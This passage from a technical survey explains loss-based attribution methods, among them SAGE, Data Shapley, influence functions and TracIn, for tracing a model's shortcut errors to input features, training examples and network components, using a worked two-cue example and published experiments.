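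A fragile cue can have a favourable loss share for as long as the pattern behind it holds. In the same model, the start time of a procedure reduced the loss most just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning, when the hospitals schedule long elective operations. The model was using the start time to recognise these operations. If the hospitals changed their timetable, this cue would make the model's predictions worse.

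The attributions also depend on whether the auditor uses training data or new data. *LLpowershap* (2024), which uses loss-based Shapley values to select features, found that pure noise features scored lower on test data than on training data. A model can memorise noise, which reduces its loss only on the training examples. A held-out sample from the same source therefore helps to identify noise features but not shortcuts.

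### SAGE and its sampling algorithm

Averaging the loss shares of every example gives one figure per feature for the whole dataset. SAGE estimates this average directly. Its payoff for a set of features $S$ is the reduction in average loss that the model achieves when it has those features and no others:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\varnothing,Y\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_S(X_S),Y\bigr)\bigr]$$

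Here $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction and $f_S(X_S)$ is its prediction averaged over the missing features. The algorithm that Covert and colleagues propose samples examples and orderings together:

1. Draw one example with its correct answer, and put the features in a random order.
2. Start with no features. The prediction is the model's average output, and its loss against the correct answer is the starting point.
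3. Add the first feature in the order. Fill in the missing ones $m$ times with values from other examples, run the model each time, and compute the loss of the average prediction.
4. Credit the feature with the fall in loss since the previous step. If the loss rose, the credit is negative.
5. Add the remaining features in the same way, then start again with a new example and a new order. After $n$ rounds, average each feature's credits.

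A round takes about $d\times m$ runs of the model. For a dataset of bank customers with 16 features, Covert and colleagues used 512 fill-in examples, which comes to about 8,000 runs per round. For MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they used 128 examples, which comes to about 100,000 runs per round.

Since each score is an average of $n$ independent credits, its standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the credits for feature $i$. The algorithm can estimate the standard error as it runs and report a confidence interval. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rounds. The interval does not include the error from using too few fill-in examples. With squared error, averaging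 only $m$ predictions adds their variance divided by $m$ to the loss, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

The alternative is to compute accurate loss shares for each example and then average them. Covert and colleagues found that this needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations to reach the same values, a factor close to the number of examples in the dataset. They required each local explanation to converge. A looser requirement would have narrowed the gap, but the local explanations would then have been too rough to use on their own.

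### How much better is SAGE than shuffling?

To test the scores, Covert and colleagues picked thousands of random subsets of features, trained a new model on each, and checked whether the subsets with the highest total scores gave the most accurate models. The table shows how strong the correlation was on five datasets.

| | Bank marketing | Bike rental | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | MNIST |
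|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-feature-out retraining | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| One feature at a time | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Retraining without one feature fails on the datasets with many overlapping features, as expected. SAGE and permutation importance give the same results to two decimal places on all five datasets, though they require very different amounts of computation. SAGE did better in a separate test on MNIST, in which the researchers retrained models on only the highest-ranked pixels. Permutation importance also gave noisy negative scores to many pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

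These tests measure how useful features are to newly trained models, but an auditor wants to know what one existing model relies on. A feature that this model ignores can still be very useful to another. The experiments also included no output attributions, so they cannot show whether attributing the loss works better than attributing the output.

The test closest to an audit used data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. Covert and colleagues made three altered versions of the test set, each with one feature encoded inconsistently. In one they moved the month forward by one, and in the other two they converted the call length from minutes to seconds or hours. Accuracy fell each time. The month's SAGE score dropped well below its value on clean validation data, and the call length's score also changed visibly. The drop in accuracy already showed that something was wrong. SAGE helped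 identify which feature was responsible, but this required comparing its scores with those from clean data. An auditor looking for a shortcut often has no clean data to compare against, because the shortcut was there from the start.

### Loss attributions for data streams

Some models keep learning after deployment, which makes any fixed set of scores go out of date. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, adapted the algorithm to this case. Each time a labelled example arrives, iSAGE runs one round with the current model and blends the new credit $\Delta_t(i)$ into the old score:

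$$\hat\phi_t(i)=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i)+\alpha\,\Delta_t(i)$$

A large $\alpha$ makes the scores respond quickly but adds noise. The fill-in examples come from a small store weighted towards recent data.

An alternative to iSAGE is to recompute SAGE on a sliding window of recent examples. Muschalik and colleagues compared the two on artificial streams that switched abruptly between tasks, using models whose correct SAGE scores they had worked out in advance. With frequent switches and a window of 1,000 examples, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.038, while the sliding window had an error of 0.420 despite using 20 times as many model evaluations. The sliding window did worse because it still contained examples from the old task after each switch.

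In a stream of electricity-market data, one price feature has no values for about the first 20,000 observations. iSAGE scores revealed when the model began to use that feature, which a plot of performance alone would not have shown. An incremental version of permutation importance revealed the same change and ranked the features similarly, so this example does not show a need for Shapley values.

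Another experiment, closer to a shortcut, uses a synthetic stream of applicants in which anyone who earns more than 75,000 receives no commission, so commission partly indicates salary. With conditional removal, commission got almost no share of the loss reduction because salary already supplied the information. An auditor using only the conditional scores would have missed that the model had learned a temporary relationship between commission and the label. Marginal removal revealed this by giving commission a substantial share.

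iSAGE also identified faulty pressure sensors in a simulated water network. The model was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and the loss was the reconstruction error. The "correct answer" was therefore each sensor's own reading, even if the sensor was faulty. This loss is useful for spotting unusual readings, but it doesn't compare them with a trusted answer. Muschalik and colleagues compared iSAGE with other measures of overall importance but did not test whether output attributions would have found the same faults.

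### Do trajectory models watch other people?

Loss attributions can also show that a model gains nothing from a feature its designers consider essential. Models that predict the paths of pedestrians and cars usually have a component for interactions, since people step aside for one another. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much this component contributes to accuracy by dividing the prediction error among the past movement of the target, whose path is being predicted, and each of its neighbours. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the target inside the model, and to remove the target's past, they replaced it with a person standing still. They then averaged the contribution of each scene's most helpful neighbour over all scenes.

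On three standard benchmarks, this score was close to zero for the models tested. A random person inserted from another time or scene contributed almost exactly as much as the real neighbours, and nearly all of the accuracy came from the target's own past. The same kinds of model did benefit from the other players on SportVU, which tracks players in professional basketball games. The models could therefore learn interactions, but doing so barely improved their accuracy on the standard benchmarks. Removing all neighbours raised the average distance error of Trajectron++, a leading model, from 0.30 to 0.31 on a pedestrian benchmark, but from 4.86 to 6.62 on the basketball data.

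Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models do not use interactions on the standard benchmarks, which is a slightly stronger claim than a loss attribution can support. As with the shortcut in the two-cue example, a share near zero could also mean that help and harm cancel out. The random-person test makes this less likely, because a model that reacted to an irrelevant person would usually predict worse. Output attribution could settle this by measuring how far the predicted path moves when a neighbour is removed, but Makansi and colleagues report only errors. They also warn against concluding from a low score that people do not influence one another, since the model may have failed to learn how they do.

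### Dividing a drop in performance between two datasets

A model may work well at one hospital and badly at another. In that case the auditor can divide the drop in performance itself. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this with Shapley values in which the players are parts of the process that generates the data. For the hand X-rays, one part might be the mix of ages and another the way in which tags depend on age. The payoff for a group $C$ of these parts is the change in average loss when only they move from the old hospital to the new one:

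$$v(C)=L(\mathcal D_C)-L(\mathcal D_{\text{source}})$$

Nobody has data from such a half-changed hospital, so the method simulates that data by reweighting examples from the old one. A classifier learns to distinguish the two hospitals' data, and its probabilities determine how much weight each example gets. This works only if everything that occurs at the new hospital also occurs at the old one, so the method would fail if the new hospital used a new design of tag.

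The auditor must also supply a causal graph showing which variables influence which others. Zhang and colleagues show why with a simple linear model, whose loss can rise by the same amount whether the inputs shifted and changed the labels or the labels shifted and changed the inputs. The auditor generally cannot tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

One of their experiments contains a planted shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, the label depends on whether a handwritten digit is below five, but is wrong for a quarter of the images. The digit's colour matches the label 85% of the time, so colour predicts the label better than shape does, and an ordinary network learns to rely on it. When the researchers changed how often colour matched the label, the method attributed the whole change in that network's accuracy to the link between colour and label. It attributed almost nothing to that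 link for a second network, trained with a technique that protects against the shortcut. The method can therefore distinguish a model that relies on a cue from one that does not. However, colour was already a separate variable in the causal graph, so someone had to suspect colour beforehand.

A test on tumour images from five hospitals lacked such a variable. The method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to changes in the images rather than changes in how images relate to diagnoses. Because the graph treated the image as a single variable, the method could not identify which part of the image was responsible.

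The method can also help find a fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the midwestern United States, deliberately leaving out many older patients, and then tested it in the South. They attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8% and reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the two regions' combined data, because they had only 250 patients from the South.

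### Direct comparisons with output attribution

Two of these research groups also ran output attributions alongside their own method. In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues planted a hidden variable that predicted the label 90% of the time and was easy to infer from two of the three inputs. A logistic regression relied heavily on it. When the researchers weakened the link between the hidden variable and the label, their method attributed the drop in accuracy to that link. For comparison, they identified which inputs had shifted, averaged the absolute SHAP values of each, and scaled the averages to sum to the drop in accuracy. They report that this baseline failed completely.

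The baseline could not have succeeded, because it attributes the output only to inputs, and the change was in the link between the hidden variable and the label. Dividing the loss among the same inputs would also have attributed nothing to that link. The test therefore shows the value of choosing the right players, but gives little evidence about whether to attribute the output or the loss.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* makes a fairer comparison because it divides both the output and the loss of its mortality classifier among the same features. The researchers trained the classifier on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. In the last four years of the test data, they converted body weight from kilograms to pounds, so everyone appeared more than twice as heavy.

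The output attributions for weight were skewed but kept the same general shape as in training, and the error would have been hard to see if the researchers had not coloured the points by survey period. The loss attributions showed the error clearly, but only for people who had died. The model predicts better survival at higher weights, so the false weights raised people's predicted chances of survival. This lowered the loss for those who did survive, so an auditor with labels only for survivors would have had no warning.

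The study also found a change that the researchers had not introduced. The output attributions for blood lead looked similar in the training and test data, but the loss attributions were much higher in the test data. The feature was contributing to the model's errors in later years even though the model was using it in much the same way.

Finally, the researchers removed features from each example in the order that each method ranked them. Removing the features that the loss attributions marked as harmful lowered the average loss, which no ranking from output attributions achieved. However, the test favored the loss attributions, because they had access to each example's correct answer and both methods were scored by the loss. A change of units is also an error in the data, which a simple plot of the weights would reveal, whereas a shortcut is a fault in what the model learned.

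A literature search found no published test that plants a shortcut in a model and then compares Shapley values of the loss with Shapley values of the output. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of ways to detect shortcuts, puts explanation techniques and checks on a model's performance in separate categories. Loss attribution combines the two. A fair test would use the same model, features and removal rule for both methods, on examples where the shortcut fails. It would also have to multiply the output shares by the labels, as in the two-cue example, so that both methods use the correct answers.

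## Tracing the loss to training examples

Loss shares for input features can show an auditor that a network relies on a hospital tag, but not which X-rays it learned this from. To find those X-rays, the auditor has to divide the loss among the training examples. The methods for doing this all try to estimate how the loss on the audit set would change if someone retrained the model without a given example. An example is helpful if removing it would raise the loss, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss.

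The two-cue model is small enough that we can compute exactly how each training example affects the loss. Suppose it is trained on 100 examples in the same proportions as before. Both cues match the label in 72 of them, only the shortcut $s$ in 18, only the legitimate cue $c$ in 8, and neither in 2. The audit set is a single example on which the shortcut fails, with $c=1$, $s=-1$ and $y=1$. The best linear fit outputs −0.38 for this example, a loss of 1.92. Removing one of the 18 examples where only the shortcut is right and refitting lowers the loss to 1.85, while removing one of the 8 where only the legitimate cue is right raises it to 2.07. Removing any other example leaves the loss unchanged, because the other examples affect only the sum of the two weights, and the output for the audit example is the difference between the weights.

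A developer with a million training images would need a million training runs to do the same. The results can also mislead when the data contain duplicates. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one of several copies probably has no effect, even if the copies together matter a lot.

### Data Shapley

The Shapley value handles duplicates better because it also includes what each copy adds when the others are absent. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats the training examples as players in a game. The payoff $V(S)$ is the accuracy or negative loss, on held-out data, of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. An example's value is its Shapley value in this game, which is the average change in performance when it is added to the training set.

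Ghorbani and Zou show that this is the only rule, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and values for separate performance scores add up. Because of the last condition, an auditor who measures performance by the loss can compute values for each audit example separately and combine them later by group, for instance by hospital.

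The players can also be groups of examples. In the two-cue model, training without any examples on which the cues disagree gives an output of 0 on the audit example and a loss of 1. Adding only the 18 shortcut examples raises the loss to 4, adding only the 8 counterexamples lowers it to 0, and adding both groups raises it to 1.92. Averaged over the two orders in which the groups can be added, the shortcut group has a value of −2.46 and the counterexamples have a value of +1.54. Their sum, −0.92, accounts for the full increase in loss from 1 to 1.92.

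With individual examples as players, the exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples, much as SAGE does for features, but they train a new model each time they add an example. To save time, they stop adding examples once performance is within a set tolerance of the full model's, and give the remaining examples in that order zero credit.

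The tolerance reflects how much the performance score varies by chance when the test set is resampled. Stopping early is reasonable because one more example makes little difference to a model already trained on many. When Ghorbani and Zou trained on only the first quarter of each order, the resulting ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from full orders. But each order of 1,000 examples can still require 1,000 training runs, which limits the method to small datasets and models that train quickly.

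Their main test was to find wrong labels. They flipped labels in three datasets: 600 of 3,000 emails for a spam filter, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs, and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. Inspecting examples from the lowest value upwards found the flipped labels sooner than ranking them by the effect of leaving each one out. That simpler ranking worked reasonably well on the flowers, but was about as good as random inspection on the emails and the clothing. Adding more noise to images also lowered their value.

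Another experiment came closer to misgeneralization. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the value of each of 22 British health centres' data for predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham it did not differ significantly between patients with and without the diagnosis. They suggest that the centre's unusual population explains its negative value. If so, correct data can be harmful too, and a negative value does not prove a labelling error.

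The values also depend on the learning algorithm. Across ten cancers, the rankings of the centres under logistic regression and under a random forest had an average correlation of only 0.52. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) adds that retraining measures an example's average contribution to the training procedure, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that the same procedure produced. This is a limitation for an auditor, who usually has to judge one particular network.

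### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from one trained model and avoid retraining. They adapt a technique that statisticians have used since the 1970s to study how single data points affect a fitted model. They calculate what happens if an example's weight in training changes very slightly, rather than removing the example.

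Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $R(\theta)$ be its average over the $n$ training examples. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum, $\hat\theta+\Delta$, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

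Because $\Delta$ is small, the first term is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was the old minimum. Dropping terms that involve $\epsilon$ times $\Delta$ leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, so

$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

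Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, the loss on an audit example $z'$ then changes by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive result means that removing $z$ raises the loss, so $z$ is helpful. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of giving $z$ more weight.

The two gradients give the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters and the direction that would lower the audit example's loss.

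The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training examples. The more a change in the parameters would spoil other predictions, the more steeply the loss curves in that direction, and the less one example can move the model that way.

In the two-cue model, raising both weights together changes the output on the 74 examples where the cues agree, and the curvature in that direction is 2.96. Raising one weight while lowering the other changes the output only on the 26 examples where they disagree, and the curvature is 1.04. A push of the same size therefore moves the model nearly three times as far in the second direction, the direction that determines how much it relies on the shortcut. The formula predicts that removing a shortcut example lowers the audit loss by 0.066, and refitting gives 0.068. It predicts that removing a counterexample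 raises the loss by 0.147, and refitting gives 0.156.

Leaving out the Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Without the Hessian, every training seven appeared to help the model recognise a test seven, because pixel values are never negative. Including the Hessian showed that many of those sevens were harmful.

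### Making the Hessian affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives its size as $(d_{in}d_{out})^2$ for a single layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs. For a layer with 4,096 of each, the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries.

Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the audit gradient step by step. They then reuse this product for every training example. But Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

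EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces these steps with an approximation that has a convenient structure. It relies on the fact that one example's gradient for a layer is the product of two much smaller vectors, the activations entering the layer and the loss gradient at its output. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on training data and record two matrices, $A$ for how the incoming activations vary together and $S$ for how the output gradients do. In the layer above, they have about 34 million entries between them.
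2. Assume that activations and output gradients are independent. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ then supply a set of directions along which the curvature can be treated separately.
3. Keep these directions, but measure the curvature along each from the actual gradients. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it makes up for part of the error in the independence assumption.
4. Rotate a gradient into these directions, divide each component by its curvature, and rotate the result back.

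*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) writes the last step, for a layer's gradient $V$ arranged as a matrix, as

$$Q_S\left(\frac{Q_S^{\top}VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right)Q_A^{\top}$$

The matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ contain the eigenvectors, $\Lambda$ contains the measured curvatures, and the division is entry by entry. The small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. Developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, so its true Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, which would make the influence formula unreliable. EK-FAC instead approximates a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature.

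*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for this purpose, on language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The method requires a lot of initial computation, which is justified only if the user needs many scores, according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). Storage is also an obstacle, because each training example's gradient has one entry for every parameter under study. Min and colleagues compress each gradient of their reward model from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving the products between gradients.

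### The original debugging experiments

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a fault that resembles a shortcut. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had returned. The retrained model wrongly predicted that many children in the test set would return.

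The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked children. Koh and Liang then picked a child whom the model had misclassified and calculated the influence of every training patient on the loss for that child. The four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Training on the one who had not returned lowered the loss, while training on the other three raised it.

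This was an easy case because the model had only four examples of children to learn from. When a shortcut appears in thousands of training images, each one contributes only a little to the error. The experiment also does not show that the loss was the right query (the quantity whose causes the auditor looks for). The model was a logistic regression with two outcomes, so by the chain rule the same four children would have ranked highest for influence on the output. The auditor needed the child's correct outcome only to tell which of the four were harmful.

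In the other experiment, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, known as self-influence. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first. Self-influence needs no audit set, but this also means it isn't based on any trusted answers. It picks out examples that the model can fit only by treating them as exceptions, not examples that follow a shortcut, because those are easy to fit.

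### TracIn

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum. Garima and colleagues avoid this assumption by following the training process itself. Suppose that at step $t$ the model learns from a single example $z$ with step size $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

If the step is small, the loss on an audit example $z'$ changes by the product of its gradient and the change in the parameters. The reduction in loss is therefore

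$$\ell(\theta_t,z')-\ell(\theta_{t+1},z')\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

A positive dot product means the step on $z$ also lowered the loss on $z'$. The TracIn score of $z$ is the sum of these products over every step that used $z$. If the reductions are exact, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the audit loss over training.

Nobody wants to replay every step, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and evaluates the product at each:

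$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z')$$

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off, so the last checkpoint alone gives noisy scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs and a later one exposed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

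In a test of TracIn, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were given wrong labels, and the images were ranked by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points. This is weak evidence on whether to attribute the loss or the output, because influence functions attribute the loss, as TracIn does, but did no better in the first fifth than representer points, which attribute the output.

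The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step according to past gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores of this general kind better match the results of retraining when the formula accounts for AdamW.

### Data Shapley without retraining

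Wang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula from the Shapley value. Their In-Run Data Shapley treats every training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and the payoff is the reduction in audit loss that the step would have achieved with only some of them. To first order, each example's contribution does not depend on the others, so its Shapley value is exactly its TracIn term. A second-order version adds a correction:

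$$\phi_z^{(t)}\approx\eta_t\,g'\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H'\sum_{j}g_j$$

Here $g'$ and $H'$ are the gradient and Hessian of the audit loss, $g_z$ is the gradient of example $z$, and the sum covers the whole batch. If the batch contains many near-copies of $z$, the second term grows, which splits the attribution among the copies.

The values describe the specific network that the run produced, which retraining cannot do. They also take little compute. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on a public collection of text called the Pile, computing first-order values barely slowed training, and computing second-order values roughly doubled the training time. About 16% of the texts raised the loss on the Pile's validation data. A new model trained without these texts reached the same test loss in about a quarter fewer steps.

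An auditor has to choose the audit set before training begins, which is a problem if nobody suspects the shortcut until later. Using saved checkpoints avoids this, but makes the method close to ordinary TracIn. The choice of optimiser again matters. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the values of the same examples by retraining with plain gradient descent and with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Their version of the in-run method, corrected for Adam, trains at about 95% of normal speed.

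### Reading both ends of the list

The two-cue model shows what such a list looks like when there is a shortcut. With the rounded weights from earlier, $f=0.3c+0.7s$, the model outputs −0.4 for the audit example (1, −1), which has label 1. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the two weights is $2(f-y)$ times the cues, or 2 × (−1.4) × (1, −1) = (−2.8, 2.8).

In the training example (−1, 1) with label 1, only the shortcut is right. The model returns 0.4, so the example's gradient is 2 × (−0.6) × (−1, 1) = (1.2, −1.2). The dot product of the two gradients is −3.36 − 3.36 = −6.72, so the example is harmful. The table gives the scores for all four kinds of training example, leaving out the step size. Its last column gives the scores at the start of training, when both weights are zero.

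| Cues that match the label | Examples per 100 | Final gradient | Final score | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut only | 18 | (1.2, −1.2) | −6.72 | −8 |
| Legitimate cue only | 8 | (−2.8, 2.8) | +15.68 | +8 |
| Neither | 2 | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who reads only the most helpful examples will see only counterexamples to the shortcut, which look like good data and are. Sorting by absolute size also puts the counterexamples first, because each one's score is more than twice as large in magnitude as a shortcut example's. The examples that led the model to rely on the shortcut are at the harmful end of the ranking. Their labels are all correct, so the auditor has to look for what they have in common instead of for mistakes.

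The counterexamples score higher because the model gets them wrong, and a large error produces a large gradient. Using early checkpoints reduces this imbalance, since both kinds of example start with scores of the same size. Dividing each gradient by its length also helps, because it gives every shortcut example a score of −1 and every counterexample +1. Garima and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples appeared in the lists for many unrelated test examples, and filtered them out. In the two-cue model, this would remove the counterexamples, so only the shortcut examples would have nonzero scores.

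The most harmful training examples were informative in one real case. A classifier sorted Wikipedia entries into categories, and the test entry was about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish politician. One of the most harmful training entries was about a pop singer who was labelled as an artist and also described in the text as a politician. The label was right, but the entry led the model to associate politicians with artists.

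Using self-influence to find labelling errors would be dangerous here. The four groups' final scores on their own losses are 0, 2.88, 15.68 and 32, in the order of the table. Someone who deleted high-scoring examples as labelling errors would remove the two where neither cue is right, then all eight counterexamples. The refitted model would depend entirely on the shortcut wherever the cues disagree, and the audit loss would rise from 1.92 to 4.

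### Changing the query

The query in these formulas can also be an output, in which case the output's gradient replaces the audit example's loss gradient. For one audit example with a single output, the chain rule makes the two gradients proportional, so the choice of query changes only which end of the list the shortcut examples occupy. They come first if the auditor asks what supported the model's prediction of −1, and last if the auditor asks what lowered the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the first kind of query. It computes a loss, but against the label the model predicted, so a high score means that removing the training example would reduce the model's confidence, whether or not the prediction was correct.

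Garima and colleagues make the same point about representer points. The examples the method identifies as supporting a prediction are helpful if the prediction is correct and harmful if it is wrong. With more than two classes, the order of the examples can also change.

Output and loss queries differ more when they are summed over several audit examples. Suppose a second audit example mirrors the first, with cues (−1, 1) and label −1. The shortcut fails on it too. Its output gradient is (−1, 1), which cancels the first example's (1, −1), so every training example scores zero for the summed output. Its loss gradient is (−2.8, 2.8), the same as the first example's, so every training example's score for the summed loss is doubled. Summing the score of whichever class the model predicted would also avoid the cancellation, because both predictions are wrong, but selecting a set of wrong predictions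 already requires knowing the correct labels.

A loss query can still return examples that have little to do with the fault, because the gradient of the loss on a sentence reflects its topic, vocabulary and grammar. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) therefore uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". It subtracts each training example's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which should largely cancel out what the sentences share. Another solution is to query with an internal concept instead of a loss.

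### The audit set decides what the method finds

The scores in the table come from an audit example where the shortcut fails. If the audit set instead has the same composition as the training data, the average loss gradient is only (0.072, 0.088), because training has brought it close to zero. The score of a shortcut example shrinks from −6.72 to −0.02. The most helpful examples are now the two where neither cue is right, which have no bearing on the choice between the cues.

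A shortcut example scores −2.40 when the shortcut is right on half of the audit set and −4.78 when it is right on 10%. The training data and the model are the same in both cases.

Noise in the audit set can also weaken attribution scores. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the inputs of the validation examples but not to their labels. They used a classifier that labels each example according to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The training examples' Shapley values moved towards zero, and fewer were positive, because the noise changed which neighbours each validation example had. An auditor who blurs X-rays to protect patients' privacy might therefore see weaker scores for reasons unrelated to the training data.

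The choice of audit set affects how much credit whole sources of data receive, as well as single examples. Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text as the audit set for their language model. Scientific papers received far more credit than expected from their share of the training data. General web pages helped in the first few steps, when the model was still learning basic English, but then became harmful, and their credit ended near zero.

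Ghorbani and Zou chose audit sets to match the conditions in which they wanted a model to work. One model learned to classify gender from a collection of photographs in which 21% of the people were women and 5% were Black. They valued each training image by its contribution to the model's accuracy on a different collection, balanced by sex and skin colour. Every training image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. They removed the images with negative values, gave more weight to the valuable ones and retrained the model, which raised its accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% on new images from the balanced collection.

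In another case, nobody had to suspect a particular group or cue in advance. The training data were 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from an image search, and the audit set was 400 images that specialists had taken and labelled. The same procedure raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8% on a further 400 specialist images. Ghorbani and Zou removed and reweighted pictures in the same step, so the gain does not measure how much harm the negative-valued pictures did. They also did not report whether those pictures shared a misleading cue or were mislabelled.

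## Tracing errors to parts inside the network

A developer who knows which X-rays caused a network to rely on a hospital tag can change the training data and retrain. Another option is to find the parts of the trained network that respond to the tag and disable them. Component attribution looks for such parts by disabling a filter, an attention head or another part, leaving the other weights unchanged, and measuring how the loss or accuracy changes. A part is harmful if disabling it lowers the loss or raises the accuracy.

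As with input features, the analyst must choose what replaces the missing part. Ghorbani and Zou fix a filter's output at its average over validation images, so that later layers still receive a signal of about the usual size. Shah and colleagues set the weights to zero. They warn that this does not truly remove a component, because it pushes the network's activations into an unusual range. The score then includes the effect of that disturbance.

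### Neuron Shapley

Disabling one part at a time can miss a fault that the network stores twice. If two filters detect the tag and either one is enough to cause the error, disabling one changes nothing. Neuron Shapley avoids this by averaging each filter's effect over subnetworks of every size. Ghorbani and Zou estimate these averages from random orderings, as they do for Data Shapley, but here they start with the full network and disable its filters one by one.

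They speed up the calculation in two ways, each of which makes it about ten times faster. Once performance drops below a threshold, they assume the network no longer works and give the remaining filters in that order zero credit. Because they only want to identify the top 100 filters, they also keep a confidence interval for each filter's value and stop sampling a filter when its interval lies clearly above or below the hundredth-largest value.

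Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, relies heavily on a few of them. Disabling the 10 with the highest values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 cut it to 8%. Disabling 20 random filters made no difference.

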